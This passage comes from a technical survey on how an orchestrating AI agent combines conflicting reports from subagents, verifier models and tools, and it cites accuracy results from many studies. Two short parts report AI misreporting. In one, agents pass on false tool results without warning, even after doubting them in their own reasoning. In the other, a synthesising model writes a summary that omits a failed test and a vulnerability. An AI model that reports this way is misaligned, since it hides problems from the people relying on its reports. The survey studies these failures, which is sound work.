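The weights break the three-way tie in favor of B's report, so the vulnerability blocks the release. Leaving out *r*, which only follows from *p* and *q*, gives the same answer. If each check was equally likely to pass or fail beforehand, the probability is 90% that the tests pass, 38% that the scan is clean, and 34% that the release is safe.

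### Estimating accuracy without known answers

An orchestrator that has never checked its agents against known answers can still learn about their accuracy from how often they agree. If two independent agents answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probabilities *c*₁ and *c*₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *c*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂). If *s* = 2*c* − 1 for each agent, then twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals *s*₁*s*₂.

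Suppose agents A, B and C have answered many yes/no questions and make errors independently. A and B agreed 66% of the time, B and C 66%, and A and C 58%. Let *s* be twice an agent's accuracy minus 1. For any two agents, the product of their *s* values is twice their agreement rate minus 1, so the three products are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. Multiplying the two products that involve B and dividing by the third gives *s*² = 0.64 for B, so *s* = 0.8 and B's accuracy is 0.9. The same method gives an accuracy of 0.7 for both A and C. Accuracies of 0.1 for B and 0.3 for A and C would produce the same agreement rates, so the orchestrator also has to assume that its agents do better than chance.

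Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method in 1979. The simplest version, which gives each agent a single accuracy, works as follows:

1. Treat all agents as equally reliable, and give each answer a probability based on how many agents chose it.
2. Estimate each agent's accuracy as the average probability of the answers it gave. An agent whose answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 gets an accuracy of 0.7.
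3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, using log-odds weights based on the new accuracies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Database researchers use similar procedures, under the name *truth discovery*, to decide which of several conflicting websites to believe.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with 1,560 questions on nine models of up to 3 billion parameters, chosen for their variety. It compared weights estimated from agreement with weights based on known answers, and using one answer per model with using the shares of eight sampled answers.

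| What each model supplies | Equal weights | Weights from known answers | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Shares of eight answers | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

Setting the weights from the models' agreement worked about as well as setting them from known answers. The best single model scored 75.0%, so the weighted vote beat it only when the models supplied more than one answer. Most of that gain came from mathematics problems, where a model other than the overall best was strongest. The method's probabilities are much too high, averaging 99% for the chosen answer, so an orchestrator can use them to pick an answer but not to judge how likely that answer is to be right.

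Dawid and Skene's full version estimates a table of errors for each agent, showing how often it gives each answer when another is correct. This takes a lot of data. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, calculates that five judges rating texts from 1 to 5 need 125 table entries, and that with 50 texts, 86% of the entries have fewer than five observations. Ahn instead describes each judge by how sharply its ratings respond to quality and where it switches from one rating to the next, which takes 25 numbers for all five judges. On news summaries, with 1,600 texts, this method matched human ratings about as well as Dawid–Skene (a correlation of 0.556 against 0.555), and with 50 texts it matched them better (0.550 against 0.529).

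### How a bloc distorts the estimates

All of these estimates depend on agents making independent errors. Suppose three agents are copies of one model that always answer alike and are right 60% of the time, while a fourth, independent agent is right 90% of the time. Independent agents would always agree only if they were always right (or always wrong), so the method estimates the copies' accuracy at 100%. The fourth agent agrees with them 58% of the time, so its estimated accuracy is 58%. This reverses the true ranking, and further rounds don't correct it because the method keeps judging every agent against the copies' answers.

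Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, found this reversal in real agents. The experiment used 13 agents built on five open base models. Agents on the same model differed in their instructions, whether they retrieved documents, or whether they took the majority of five sampled answers. The Qwen agents also used two model sizes. The table shows the agents' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

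| Base model | Agents | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 43–49% |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 76–83% |
| Mistral, Phi-3.5, Gemma 2 | 1 each | 61–63% |

On 160 MMLU questions, majority voting scored 62.4% and Dawid–Skene 50.0%. Dawid–Skene chose the most common answer among the six Llama agents on 98.8% of the questions, but the Llama agents' most common answer was right just 47% of the time. Dawid–Skene also tended to rank more accurate agents lower. The rank correlation between its accuracy estimates and the agents' true accuracy was −0.62, where −1 is an exactly reversed ranking. On simulated independent agents, the same code scored 99.2% and majority voting 97.8%, so the dependence between the real agents caused the failure.

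### Using what one answer predicts about another

Ai and colleagues use *first-order information* to mean the agents' accuracies. *Second-order information* is how one agent's answer predicts another's, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Their *Optimal Weight* method is the log-odds rule, and they estimate the accuracies it needs in two ways. OW-L finds the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement, much like the calculation for A, B and C. OW-I provisionally treats the answers chosen by another rule, *Inverse Surprising Popularity* (ISP), as correct and counts how often each agent matches them.

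ISP adapts a 2017 method for human crowds by Dražen Prelec and colleagues, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the participants' own answers would predict. ISP instead predicts each agent's vote from answers the other agents did *not* give. It calculates how often the agent would choose each option if another agent had answered differently, and averages over the other agents. It then picks the answer whose actual votes exceed this prediction by the most.

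For example, suppose two of four agents are always right and the other two answer yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. The reliable agents answer "yes" and the coin-tossers answer "no", so a majority vote is tied. If one reliable agent had said "no", the other would have too, while the coin-tossers' answers predict nothing. ISP therefore gives expected counts of 1.67 votes for "yes" and 2.33 for "no". "Yes" wins because its two votes are more than expected.

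However, the orchestrator would see the same pattern if the first two agents were copies that answered each question with the same coin toss. They would always agree with each other, and their answers would be unrelated to the other agents' answers. ISP would again choose their answer, but it would be right only half the time. No method that uses only the agents' answers can distinguish these two cases.

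In Ai and colleagues' tests with four fairly strong models from different developers, including GPT-4o, OW-L scored 90.4% on MMLU, ISP 90.0%, and majority voting 89.3%, but the best single model scored 91.0%. On two other datasets, OW-L beat the best single model by about half a percentage point. The gain over majority voting was larger on MMLU questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, with 24.8% answered correctly, compared with 17.2% for majority voting.

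The methods did worse on Berti-Equille's 13 agents. On MMLU, ISP scored 63.9%, not significantly better than majority voting's 62.4%, and OW-I scored 58.7%. Both were significantly worse than majority voting on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong options are popular misconceptions. These results are consistent with the methods wrongly treating a bloc's agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### Discounting a bloc

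Another remedy is to reduce the weight of agents that are likely to repeat one another. If *k* agents are near-copies, giving each a weight of 1/*k* makes them count as about one agent. Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, combines this discount with the simple version of Dawid–Skene and alternates between two updates:

- **Truth update.** Each agent adds the expected logarithm of its reliability to the score of the answer it chose. It adds the expected logarithm of its error rate, spread evenly over the wrong options, to the score of every other answer. The agent's discount multiplies all these contributions, and the totals then determine the probability of each answer.
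- **Reliability update.** Each agent has a tally of right answers and a tally of wrong ones, both of which start from a fixed prior value. If its answer to a question has a probability of 0.8, the first tally grows by 0.8 and the second by 0.2. The agent's reliability is the first tally's share of the total.

The discount can divide each agent's weight by the number of agents on the same base model. If the orchestrator doesn't know the base models, it can count how many other agents match an agent's answers more often than some threshold. On MMLU, with a threshold of 0.5, this recovered the five base models from the answers alone. A third version looked for agents that shared errors, but it treated any answer that differed from the current consensus as an error. When a bloc controlled the consensus, its members appeared to make no errors, so the discount missed them.

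| Benchmark | Majority | Dawid–Skene | BP-TD, by base model | Best agent, chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 160 questions | 62.4% | 50.0% | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| SciQ (school science) | 96.9% | 96.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 80.1% |
| ARC (school-level reasoning) | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.9% | 90.5% |

BP-TD's gain over majority voting was statistically significant only on MMLU. The gain was smaller but still significant on 10,000 MMLU questions, where BP-TD scored 70.7% and majority voting scored 67.4%, a difference of about 320 correct answers. Nearly all of the gain came from the discount. The first truth update is a vote with discounted weights, and it already scored 71.7% on the 160 questions. Repeating the updates without the discount lowered accuracy to 51.3%. Repeating them is useful for rating the agents, because with a discount based on agreement,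 the estimated reliabilities had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the agents' true accuracies.

The discount helped because the largest bloc in this pool, the six Llama agents, was also the weakest. Berti-Equille also formed 713 smaller pools from the same agents and ran each on all four benchmarks. Among the randomly drawn pools where the largest bloc was not the most accurate, discounting beat majority voting in 98% on MMLU, with a median gain of 10 percentage points, and in 87% on ARC. Where the largest bloc was the most accurate, discounting lost to majority voting in 84% on MMLU and 77% on ARC. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent to the full pool raised majority voting's score on MMLU from 61% to 81%, while discounting stayed at about 71% because it treated the copies as one agent.

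*Hidden Clones* reports a similar pattern for 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from the Qwen2.5 family. Giving each family one vote, with extra weight for accurate families, gained 0.5 percentage points over log-odds weights for individual models on one benchmark and 0.25 on another. The same method lost 0.6 points on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. The best models there belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, and two models from other families were right less than half the time. A gentler discount divides each model's weight by its family's size to the power 0.4, so five equally weighted models from one family count as about 2.6. Combined with a bonus for families that contain a strong model, this discount gained 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three benchmarks, but setting these weights requires known answers.

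It would be useful to tell in advance whether an orchestrator's largest bloc is right more often than the other agents. Berti-Equille tried two statistics that can be computed without knowing the correct answers: how often the bloc's answer matches that of the remaining agents, and how often discounting changes the result. Over all 2,852 combinations of pool and benchmark, neither was much better than a coin toss at predicting whether discounting would help. Other statistics might do better, but the example with the coin-tossers shows that agreement alone can't always reveal whether the bloc is right more often.

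Ahn found a statistic that predicts when reliability weights will beat a plain average of ratings. It measures how unevenly the judges agree with the rest of the panel, and its correlation with the gain from weighting was 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.61 on another. It works well for spotting stray judges, such as the random raters Ahn added. A bloc of weak judges that agree with one another is a different problem, and Ahn leaves dependence between judges to future work.

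### What a few known answers are worth

Berti-Equille also tested a much simpler method: check every agent on a few questions with known answers, then use only the best agent. With 20 such questions, this beat every aggregation method in the study on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. On MMLU it scored 80.5%, compared with 71.1% for discounting by base model, and it was already ahead with five questions. On SciQ almost every agent was right, so the choice made little difference.

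Twenty questions were enough because the agents' accuracies differed so much. An agent that is right 80% of the time will usually get about 16 out of 20, while one that is right 45% of the time will get about 9. The test may rank two Qwen agents in the wrong order, but choosing the slightly worse one reduces accuracy only a little. Telling apart two models with accuracies of 85% and 83% would take well over 2,000 questions if their errors were independent, but an orchestrator that picked the wrong one would lose only two percentage points of accuracy.

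Using the same few known answers in other ways helped less. When Berti-Equille used ten of them to set the agreement threshold for the discount, accuracy on MMLU was 66.9%, compared with 71.3% for a rule that sets the threshold without known answers. Giving BP-TD the correct answers to up to 20% of the questions, and holding them fixed, barely changed its accuracy on the rest.

Picking one agent also leaves that agent's mistakes uncorrected. Rozza and colleagues' weighted vote beat the best of their nine models because different models were best at different tasks. An orchestrator with enough questions with known answers could choose a separate agent for each kind of claim, for example one for test results and another for vulnerabilities. In software work, such questions are often easy to find, because the orchestrator can ask its agents about old versions whose test results are on record.

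### Why studies rank the methods differently

Two further methods model the dependence between sources in more detail, and both did well in their own tests. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores reflect both the true quality of a text and hidden influences that affect several judges at once, such as a preference for long answers. It separates direct links between pairs of judges from factors that many judges share. One version takes the strongest shared factor to be quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. In tests with 11 to 20 small judges, one of CARE's two versions had the best result on 11 of 12 benchmarks. Dawid–Skene's results varied widely. It beat majority voting by 73.5% to 69.1% at detecting toxic comments, but lost by 55.1% to 70.1% at choosing the better of two answers.

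Balasubramanian and colleagues use an *Ising model*, from physics, in which each pair of judges has a number for how strongly they tend to vote together or apart. If these numbers are the same for true and false claims, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If the numbers differ, agreement between two particular judges is itself evidence about the claim. In a constructed example with three judges, treating the votes as independent gives "yes" a probability of 97%, while the correct probability is 4%. When six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether a passage answers a question, the version that lets the numbers differ was 90% accurate, compared with 82% for a weighted majority.

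| Study | Sources | Task | Majority vote | Study's method | Best single source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | 4 models from different developers | MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Rozza and colleagues | 9 small, varied models | Mixed questions | 63.0% | 76.9% | 75.0% |
| Berti-Equille | 13 agents on 5 models | MMLU | 62.4% | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 models in 8 families | Questions about images | 86.3% | 86.9% | 86.3% |
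| Zhao and colleagues | 11–20 small judges | Choosing the better summary | 60.0% | 81.4% | – |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | 6 larger judges | Relevance of a passage | 80% | 90% | – |

The rankings probably differ mainly because the pools differ in make-up. Estimating reliability from agreement works when the sources are varied, as in Rozza and colleagues' study, but fails when a weak bloc dominates, as in Berti-Equille's. CARE depends on a similar assumption, because a large enough bloc can make its preferences the strongest shared factor. No weighting can improve results much when the sources are few, strong and similar in accuracy, as in Ai and colleagues' main test.

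The tasks also differ, so direct comparisons are unfair to some methods. On Berti-Equille's MMLU questions, CARE scored 58.0%, below majority voting. But its published code can't handle agents with identical answers, so Berti-Equille had to modify it, and also had to turn each option into a separate yes-or-no item. The Ising method covers only yes-or-no questions, so Berti-Equille used a rough substitute, which scored 62.0%. An older method for correlated websites scored 74.3% on the same questions, not significantly different from BP-TD's 75.1% after tuning with known answers.

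Berti-Equille's agents all ran on open models of at most 14 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The agents also varied unusually widely in accuracy. Agents on stronger models may vary less, which would reduce both the benefit of choosing the best one and the harm of counting them equally. Blocs could still be a problem, though, if an orchestrator runs several subagents on the same strong model.

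## How should the results of verifiers and tools be combined with agents' opinions?

Weighted voting suits agents that give opinions about the same facts. A test run, a database lookup or a proof check gives more direct evidence of the facts. In the release case, running the tests on the current version settles claim *p*. Three subagents that read the code and expect the tests to pass have only predicted the result. If the orchestrator counted a failed run as a fourth vote, the three predictions would outvote it.

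### Constraint, revision or evidence

An orchestrator can treat a tool's result as a *constraint* by adding it to μ and then merging the reports as before. If a test run on the current version fails, for example, only (0,1,0) and (0,0,0) are permitted. The sum rule then picks (0,1,0), which is C's report, and this breaks the three-way tie. Because the run settles the test result, only the subagents' votes on the scan can still affect the outcome.

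The second treatment is *belief revision*, which describes how one set of beliefs should change when completely reliable new information arrives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend tells you Rob has no children, and then Rob tells you he has one. You drop the old belief and whatever depended on it, and keep the rest. Likewise, an orchestrator that has concluded (1,1,1) and then sees a test fail should withdraw *p* and *r* but keep *q*.

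The two treatments can give different answers. In the earlier panel of seven subagents, two submitted A's report, three B's and two C's. The sum rule went against the majority on the scan and returned (1,0,0), which includes a vulnerability. If a test run then fails, the closest permitted answer to (1,0,0) is (0,0,0), so revising the merged answer keeps the vulnerability. Merging the seven reports again, with the failure as a constraint, gives (0,1,0). This agrees with the majority on the scan, because the failed test already accounts for "unsafe".

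An orchestrator should keep the original reports and merge them again when a tool's result comes in. Dietrich and List (2024) studied when revising opinions before aggregating them gives the same result as revising afterward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they proved an impossibility theorem about this.

Both treatments assume that the tool's result can't be wrong. The third treats the result as *evidence* with known error rates, so the result makes a claim more or less probable without settling it.

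### What a tool's result settles

Treating a tool's result as a constraint is appropriate when it settles the exact claim being judged, as a calculator does for a sum. Often a tool settles only a narrower claim. For example, a log might establish that 212 tests passed on version 3.1 on Monday morning without establishing that the current version is sound.

| Problem | Example | Use of the result |
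|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | The tests ran on another version | None for this version, so run them again |
| Stale result | The scan used last month's list of vulnerabilities | Weak evidence about today's list |
| Narrow test | The tests cover only part of the code | A failure proves a fault, a pass is evidence of soundness |
| Unreliable test | A test sometimes fails at random | Evidence in both directions |

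Wrong input is easy to miss because the tool works correctly and gives no error. For example, a proof checker can accept a valid proof of a theorem other than the one the user needed. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) lists the ways a model can cause such problems itself: choosing the wrong tool, passing it the wrong arguments or misreading its output.

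Suppose the subagents' reports make it 60% likely that a module has no serious fault. A narrow test suite catches 60% of serious faults and never fails a sound module. If the module fails, it must have a serious fault, but if it passes, the probability that it is sound rises only to 79%, because 40% of faulty modules would also pass.

### What models do when a tool contradicts their memory

The orchestrator is usually a language model that learned many facts in training. If a tool's result contradicts what the model learned, either could be wrong. Cheng and colleagues had seven models answer the same questions twice, once from memory and once with tools.

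| Model | Answers conflict | Tool answer right | Memory right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |

Always trusting the tool would have settled about half of GPT-4o's conflicts correctly, but only 7% of QwQ's. The tool-based answers depend on how well each model used its tools, so QwQ's low figure doesn't necessarily mean the tools were faulty.

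To judge how a model handles such a conflict, researchers need to know which side is right. In earlier experiments, they often simulated conflicts by writing evidence that contradicted what a model remembered (*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, 2023). In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models 542 factual questions without tools, then repeated each question with a tool result that they had made either correct or incorrect, so they knew whether each side was right.

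- When memory was wrong and the tool right, they followed the tool in 86–93% of cases.
- When memory was right and the tool wrong, they kept their correct answer in only 6.5–17%.
- When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78–86%.

In a sample of 120 answers that followed an incorrect tool, none mentioned the disagreement. A 70-billion-parameter model kept its correct answer more often, but only 21% of the time.

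Larger and newer models also defer to false results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools and replaced the relevant part of each tool's output with something plausible but false. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | False result adopted | Adopted despite a correct answer without the tool |
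|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Subagent that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted roughly half of the false results. They adopted 33–40% on questions they had answered correctly without tools. When a subagent instead read a long document and reported a false claim about it, the main agents adopted the claim 94.7% of the time.

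Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose a model gets 90% of calculations right, a code executor gets 99% right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the executor is right about 91% of the time. The experiments deliberately supplied false results, so they measure the harm from deference but not its usual benefit. But the agents should have checked some of those results. When Yang and colleagues replaced search results with unrelated values, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the agents adopted them 12.6% of the time. Some agents questioned a false result in their written reasoning, and even gave the correct answer there, but then passed on the false one, rarely with a warning.

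Labeling a result as tool output seems to make agents more likely to accept it. Agents adopted false calculations much more often when they came from a code tool than when the user supplied the same numbers. In Varlamov and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B was 35 percentage points less likely to repeat a false value when it was presented as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, but the format made no clear difference for three of the five models.

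A reliability signal may not help if the agent has to request it. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a trained classifier that predicts a scientific paper's subject partly from its citation links. A separate call returned a score meant to flag likely errors. Agents on a 7-billion-parameter model gave the classifier's answer 98–99% of the time, and in 83% of cases they made only one call, which returned the label, so they never saw the score. The instructions encouraged them to consult the tool, but not to copy it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model copied the classifier only about 60% of the time, so within this small range, more capable models deferred more.

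Attempts to correct agents' deference to tools have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues found that telling agents to verify results made them adopt fewer false results from all three tools, while largely preserving accuracy when the tools were right. Varlamov and colleagues found a worse trade-off in their smaller models. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B to assess which source was more likely correct, the share of its own correct answers that it kept rose by 32 percentage points, but the share of correct tool results that it followed fell by 9 points. It also became 54 points less likely to withhold an answer after a tool reported an error. Fine-tuning on examples of both kinds of conflict helped two of the four models without detectably reducing how often they followed correct tools. In a third, it mostly produced general distrust of tools.

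### What a verifier's approval is worth

A verifier that is itself a language model makes mistakes in both directions, so the orchestrator should treat its verdict as evidence. Suppose the subagents' reports make an answer 60% likely to be right. The verifier approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent of the subagents'. Out of 100 such answers:

| Verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Probability that the answer is right |
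|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 54 | 12 | 54/66, or 82% |
| Rejects | 6 | 28 | 6/34, or 18% |

Approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. The approval therefore counts as much as an independent vote from an agent that is right 75% of the time, and the rejection as much as a vote from an agent that is right 87.5% of the time.

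The starting probability also matters. If 10% of the answers are right, an approved answer is only 25% likely to be right. An orchestrator that generates many poor answers and keeps the first one approved will usually keep a wrong one.

If a second verifier with the same error rates also approved, and its errors were independent, the probability that the answer is right would rise from 82% to 93%. Suppose instead that the second verifier runs on the same model, repeats the first verdict half the time, and judges independently the rest of the time. After a first approval, it would approve 95% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, so its approval would multiply the odds by only 1.46 and raise the probability to 87%. If it always repeated the first verdict, the probability would stay at 82%. A rejection from the half-dependent verifier can only come from an independent judgment, so it is as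 strong evidence as a rejection from a fully independent verifier and would lower the probability to 39%, but it would occur half as often.

The calculation needs error rates measured on answers already known to be right or wrong, because a verifier's own confidence can be far off. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong, and asked them to pick the correct one. GPT-4o was right on 50% of the pairs, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 39 percentage points on average. Even the most accurate model, Qwen3-235B, was right on 77% and had an average gap of 12 points.

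### Combining weak verifiers

Models can often produce a right answer among many attempts but fail to pick it out. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the selection by combining 33 verifiers. Some were language models prompted as judges, and others were reward models, which are trained to score answers. Their success at choosing answers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a plain average of their scores gave the weak ones too much influence. When many correct answers were already known, weighting the verifiers beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points.

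Their method, Weaver, needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, which can mean just five to ten:

1. Convert every score to "approve" or "reject", and drop verifiers of low quality.
2. Use the few known answers to estimate how often the generated answers are right.
3. Estimate each verifier's error rates from how often pairs of verifiers approve the same answers.
4. Combine the verdicts with Bayes' rule, and choose the answer most likely to be right.

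Step 3 infers error rates from agreement, as in the earlier calculation for A, B and C. For example, two independent verifiers with the error rates from the example above would both approve 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 52.2% of the answers.

Llama 3.3 70B generated the answers, and the verifiers were of similar size or smaller. Weaver's choices averaged 87.7% accuracy across reasoning and mathematics tasks, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, and 69.0% for GPT-4o. Weaver beat majority voting by 13.5% and plain averaging of the scores by 17.1%. Running 33 verifiers takes a lot of computation, but a 400-million-parameter model trained on Weaver's combined scores kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

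Steps 3 and 4 assume that the verifiers' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. This assumption can cause the same problem here as it did for the bloc of Llama agents under Dawid–Skene. Suppose three verifiers have the error rates in the example, but each pair is as dependent as the two that share a model. Each pair then approves the same answer 59.1% of the time instead of 52.2%. A method that assumes independence would attribute the extra agreement to accuracy, and estimate that each verifier approves 98% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones. It would then give an answer with two approvals a 98% probability of being right, when the correct figure is 87%. Weaver's large, varied pool of verifiers may have limited this error, but an orchestrator whose verifiers all run on one model lacks that protection.

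### Merging evidence instead of verdicts

Williamson (2015), in *Deliberation, Judgement and the Nature of Evidence*, argues that a group should merge its members' evidence rather than their beliefs or verdicts. The group should then work out how probable the merged evidence makes each claim, and decide whether to accept the claim by considering how bad each kind of error would be. In the release case, the last step would set how probable *r* must be before the software ships.

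Williamson gives three reasons against merging beliefs or verdicts directly. First, beliefs can contain arbitrary elements. If everyone in a group expects a football team to win out of blind optimism, merging their beliefs makes the group expect it too, although nobody has any evidence for it. Copies of one model can also share an unfounded belief. Second, a verdict does not show how strong the evidence behind it is, so a guess can count as much as a thorough check. Third, direct merging is subject to impossibility theorems.

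*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second reason with a coin. Ahmed has seen 100 tosses, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen 10, with 3 heads. Both put the chance of heads at 0.3, but their estimates alone don't show how much evidence each has or whether they saw any of the same tosses. If each then sees ten more tosses, all heads, the share of heads rises to 36% for Ahmed but 65% for Beatrice. Their combined evidence before those extra tosses is 33 heads in 110 if they watched different tosses, but 30 in 100 if Beatrice's were among Ahmed's.

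In the release case, suppose A and B read the log of a test run that stopped halfway, while C's run finished and found a failing test. A and C scanned for vulnerabilities using last month's list, while B used today's list and found a match. All three examined the same version, and each gives the same report as before. Together, the evidence shows a failed test and a vulnerability, so the answer is (0,0,0). No subagent reported that answer, the majority is wrong about both checks, and the sum rule ranks (0,0,0) last among the permitted answers.

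The drawback is that subagents have to pass on their evidence and the orchestrator has to read it again, when avoiding that reading was one reason to delegate. The orchestrator may also understand a scan less well than a subagent with specialised instructions. To reduce the reading, each report can include the version, the command and the decisive lines of output, with the full log available if reports conflict. If the sources can't share their evidence, Babic and colleagues' method no longer gives an answer, though it can still show which combinations of estimates would be reasonable.

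A more serious objection is that sources can disagree about what counts as evidence. One subagent may take a test result for granted while another has information that the test fails at random. Williamson accepts this objection and changes the postulates for merging. Konieczny and Pino Pérez's rules combine all the reports whenever they are compatible, but Williamson thinks a group need not accept something just because one member takes it for granted. If one source's evidence contradicts the others', Williamson would leave the point open no matter how many sources are against it. Merging evidence this way avoids some errors of majority voting but settles fewer conflicts.

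The third reason is also weaker than it looks. Stegenga (2013), in *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence*, proves a result like Arrow's for combining different kinds of evidence about one hypothesis, so combining evidence instead of verdicts does not by itself avoid the impossibility theorems. The reason to combine evidence is that it contains information that verdicts leave out. This is also why forwarding the specifications worked better than pooling probabilities in the compatibility task described earlier.

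### Rereading only where the reasoning diverges

AgentAuditor, the method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, reduces the cost of rereading. It compares the agents' written reasoning, but only at the points where they part ways:

1. Split each agent's reasoning into short steps.
2. Build a tree, merging steps that are similar in meaning. Agents share a branch for as long as their reasoning agrees.
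3. At each fork, give an auditor model the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch.
4. Have the auditor choose a branch after checking facts, logic, the problem's conditions and any added assumptions.
5. Continue to the next fork until one answer remains. The system can keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

The auditor is also trained on forks where the correct branch is known, including some where most agents took the wrong one, so that it learns not to favor the more popular branch.

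The tests used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in four existing multi-agent systems. Across four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. A language model that judged the agents' full reasoning did about as well as majority voting. The table shows why, using results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, split by whether the majority or only a minority of agents was right. The token counts, which measure how much text each method reads and writes, are averages over all tasks.

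| Method | Correct when the majority is right | Correct when only a minority is right | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | – |
| Model judges full reasoning | 89.6% | 6.7% | 1,762 |
| Model solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% | 2,046 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 973 |

A method that sometimes overrules the majority gains on problems where only a minority is right and loses on problems where the majority is right. At these rates, AgentAuditor beats majority voting if only a minority is right on more than about 4% of the problems. For the model judge to beat it, that share would have to be more than about 61%.

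Some of the gain may come from the auditor's training rather than the tree. The gain also shrinks as the agents improve. On GSM8K it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored about 93% with majority voting. The auditor can only choose among the lines of reasoning it receives. If every agent misread the problem the same way, the tree has no fork at the mistake, and running a tool on the claim in question would be more useful than another reading.

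## Should a language model, a formula or a discussion settle the conflict?

To turn the reports and tool results into an answer, an orchestrator can have a language model read every report and write a conclusion, apply an explicit rule such as distance-based merging, or let the subagents discuss their reports before they vote. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) found similar methods in systems of cooperating language models, most of which decide by majority vote, by a judge model, or by discussion until nobody objects.

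### When a language model writes the synthesis

Having a model read everything is the easiest method to set up because it needs no agenda or constraints. The model can also use reasons, version numbers and caveats that a row of true-or-false marks leaves out, as it did with the specifications in the compatibility task described earlier.

The drawback is that the finished text may not show how the model settled a conflict, or that there was one. In the release case, a model could read the reports from A, B and C and write that testing and scanning went largely well, with isolated concerns. That summary is defensible, since two of the three subagents passed each check, but it omits the failed test, the vulnerability, and two subagents' verdicts that the release was unsafe. On another run, the same model might open with the vulnerability and recommend a delay.

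Prompts can make this worse. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) lists five instructions for a "representative agent" that reads the other agents' responses. All five call for a single conclusion, and none calls for any mention of disagreement. This suits an experiment with multiple-choice questions, but an orchestrator with such a prompt would not report that the agents disagreed.

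Syntheses also tend to favour the majority. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* cites several studies in which summaries of conflicting opinions left out minority views and implied a consensus that did not exist. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* uses the term "confabulation consensus" for agents that reach the same wrong answer by similar reasoning. A model that reads their reports sees the wrong argument several times and the right one perhaps once, which makes the error harder to spot. This may be why the model judge in that paper's tests rarely sided with a correct minority.

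*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how a merging model affects accuracy by giving seven tests to five copies of Qwen2.5-7B. In one setup, a central agent read the copies' answers in each round and wrote an updated answer. In another, the copies read one another's answers, revised their own, and then voted.

| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics | Average of the five other tests | Average of all seven |
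|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 81% | 87% | 67% | 72% |
| Central agent, two rounds | 43% | 73% | 69% | 66% |
| Discussion, two rounds, then a vote | 76% | 89% | 70% | 74% |
| Vote without discussion | 99% | 94% | 69% | 77% |

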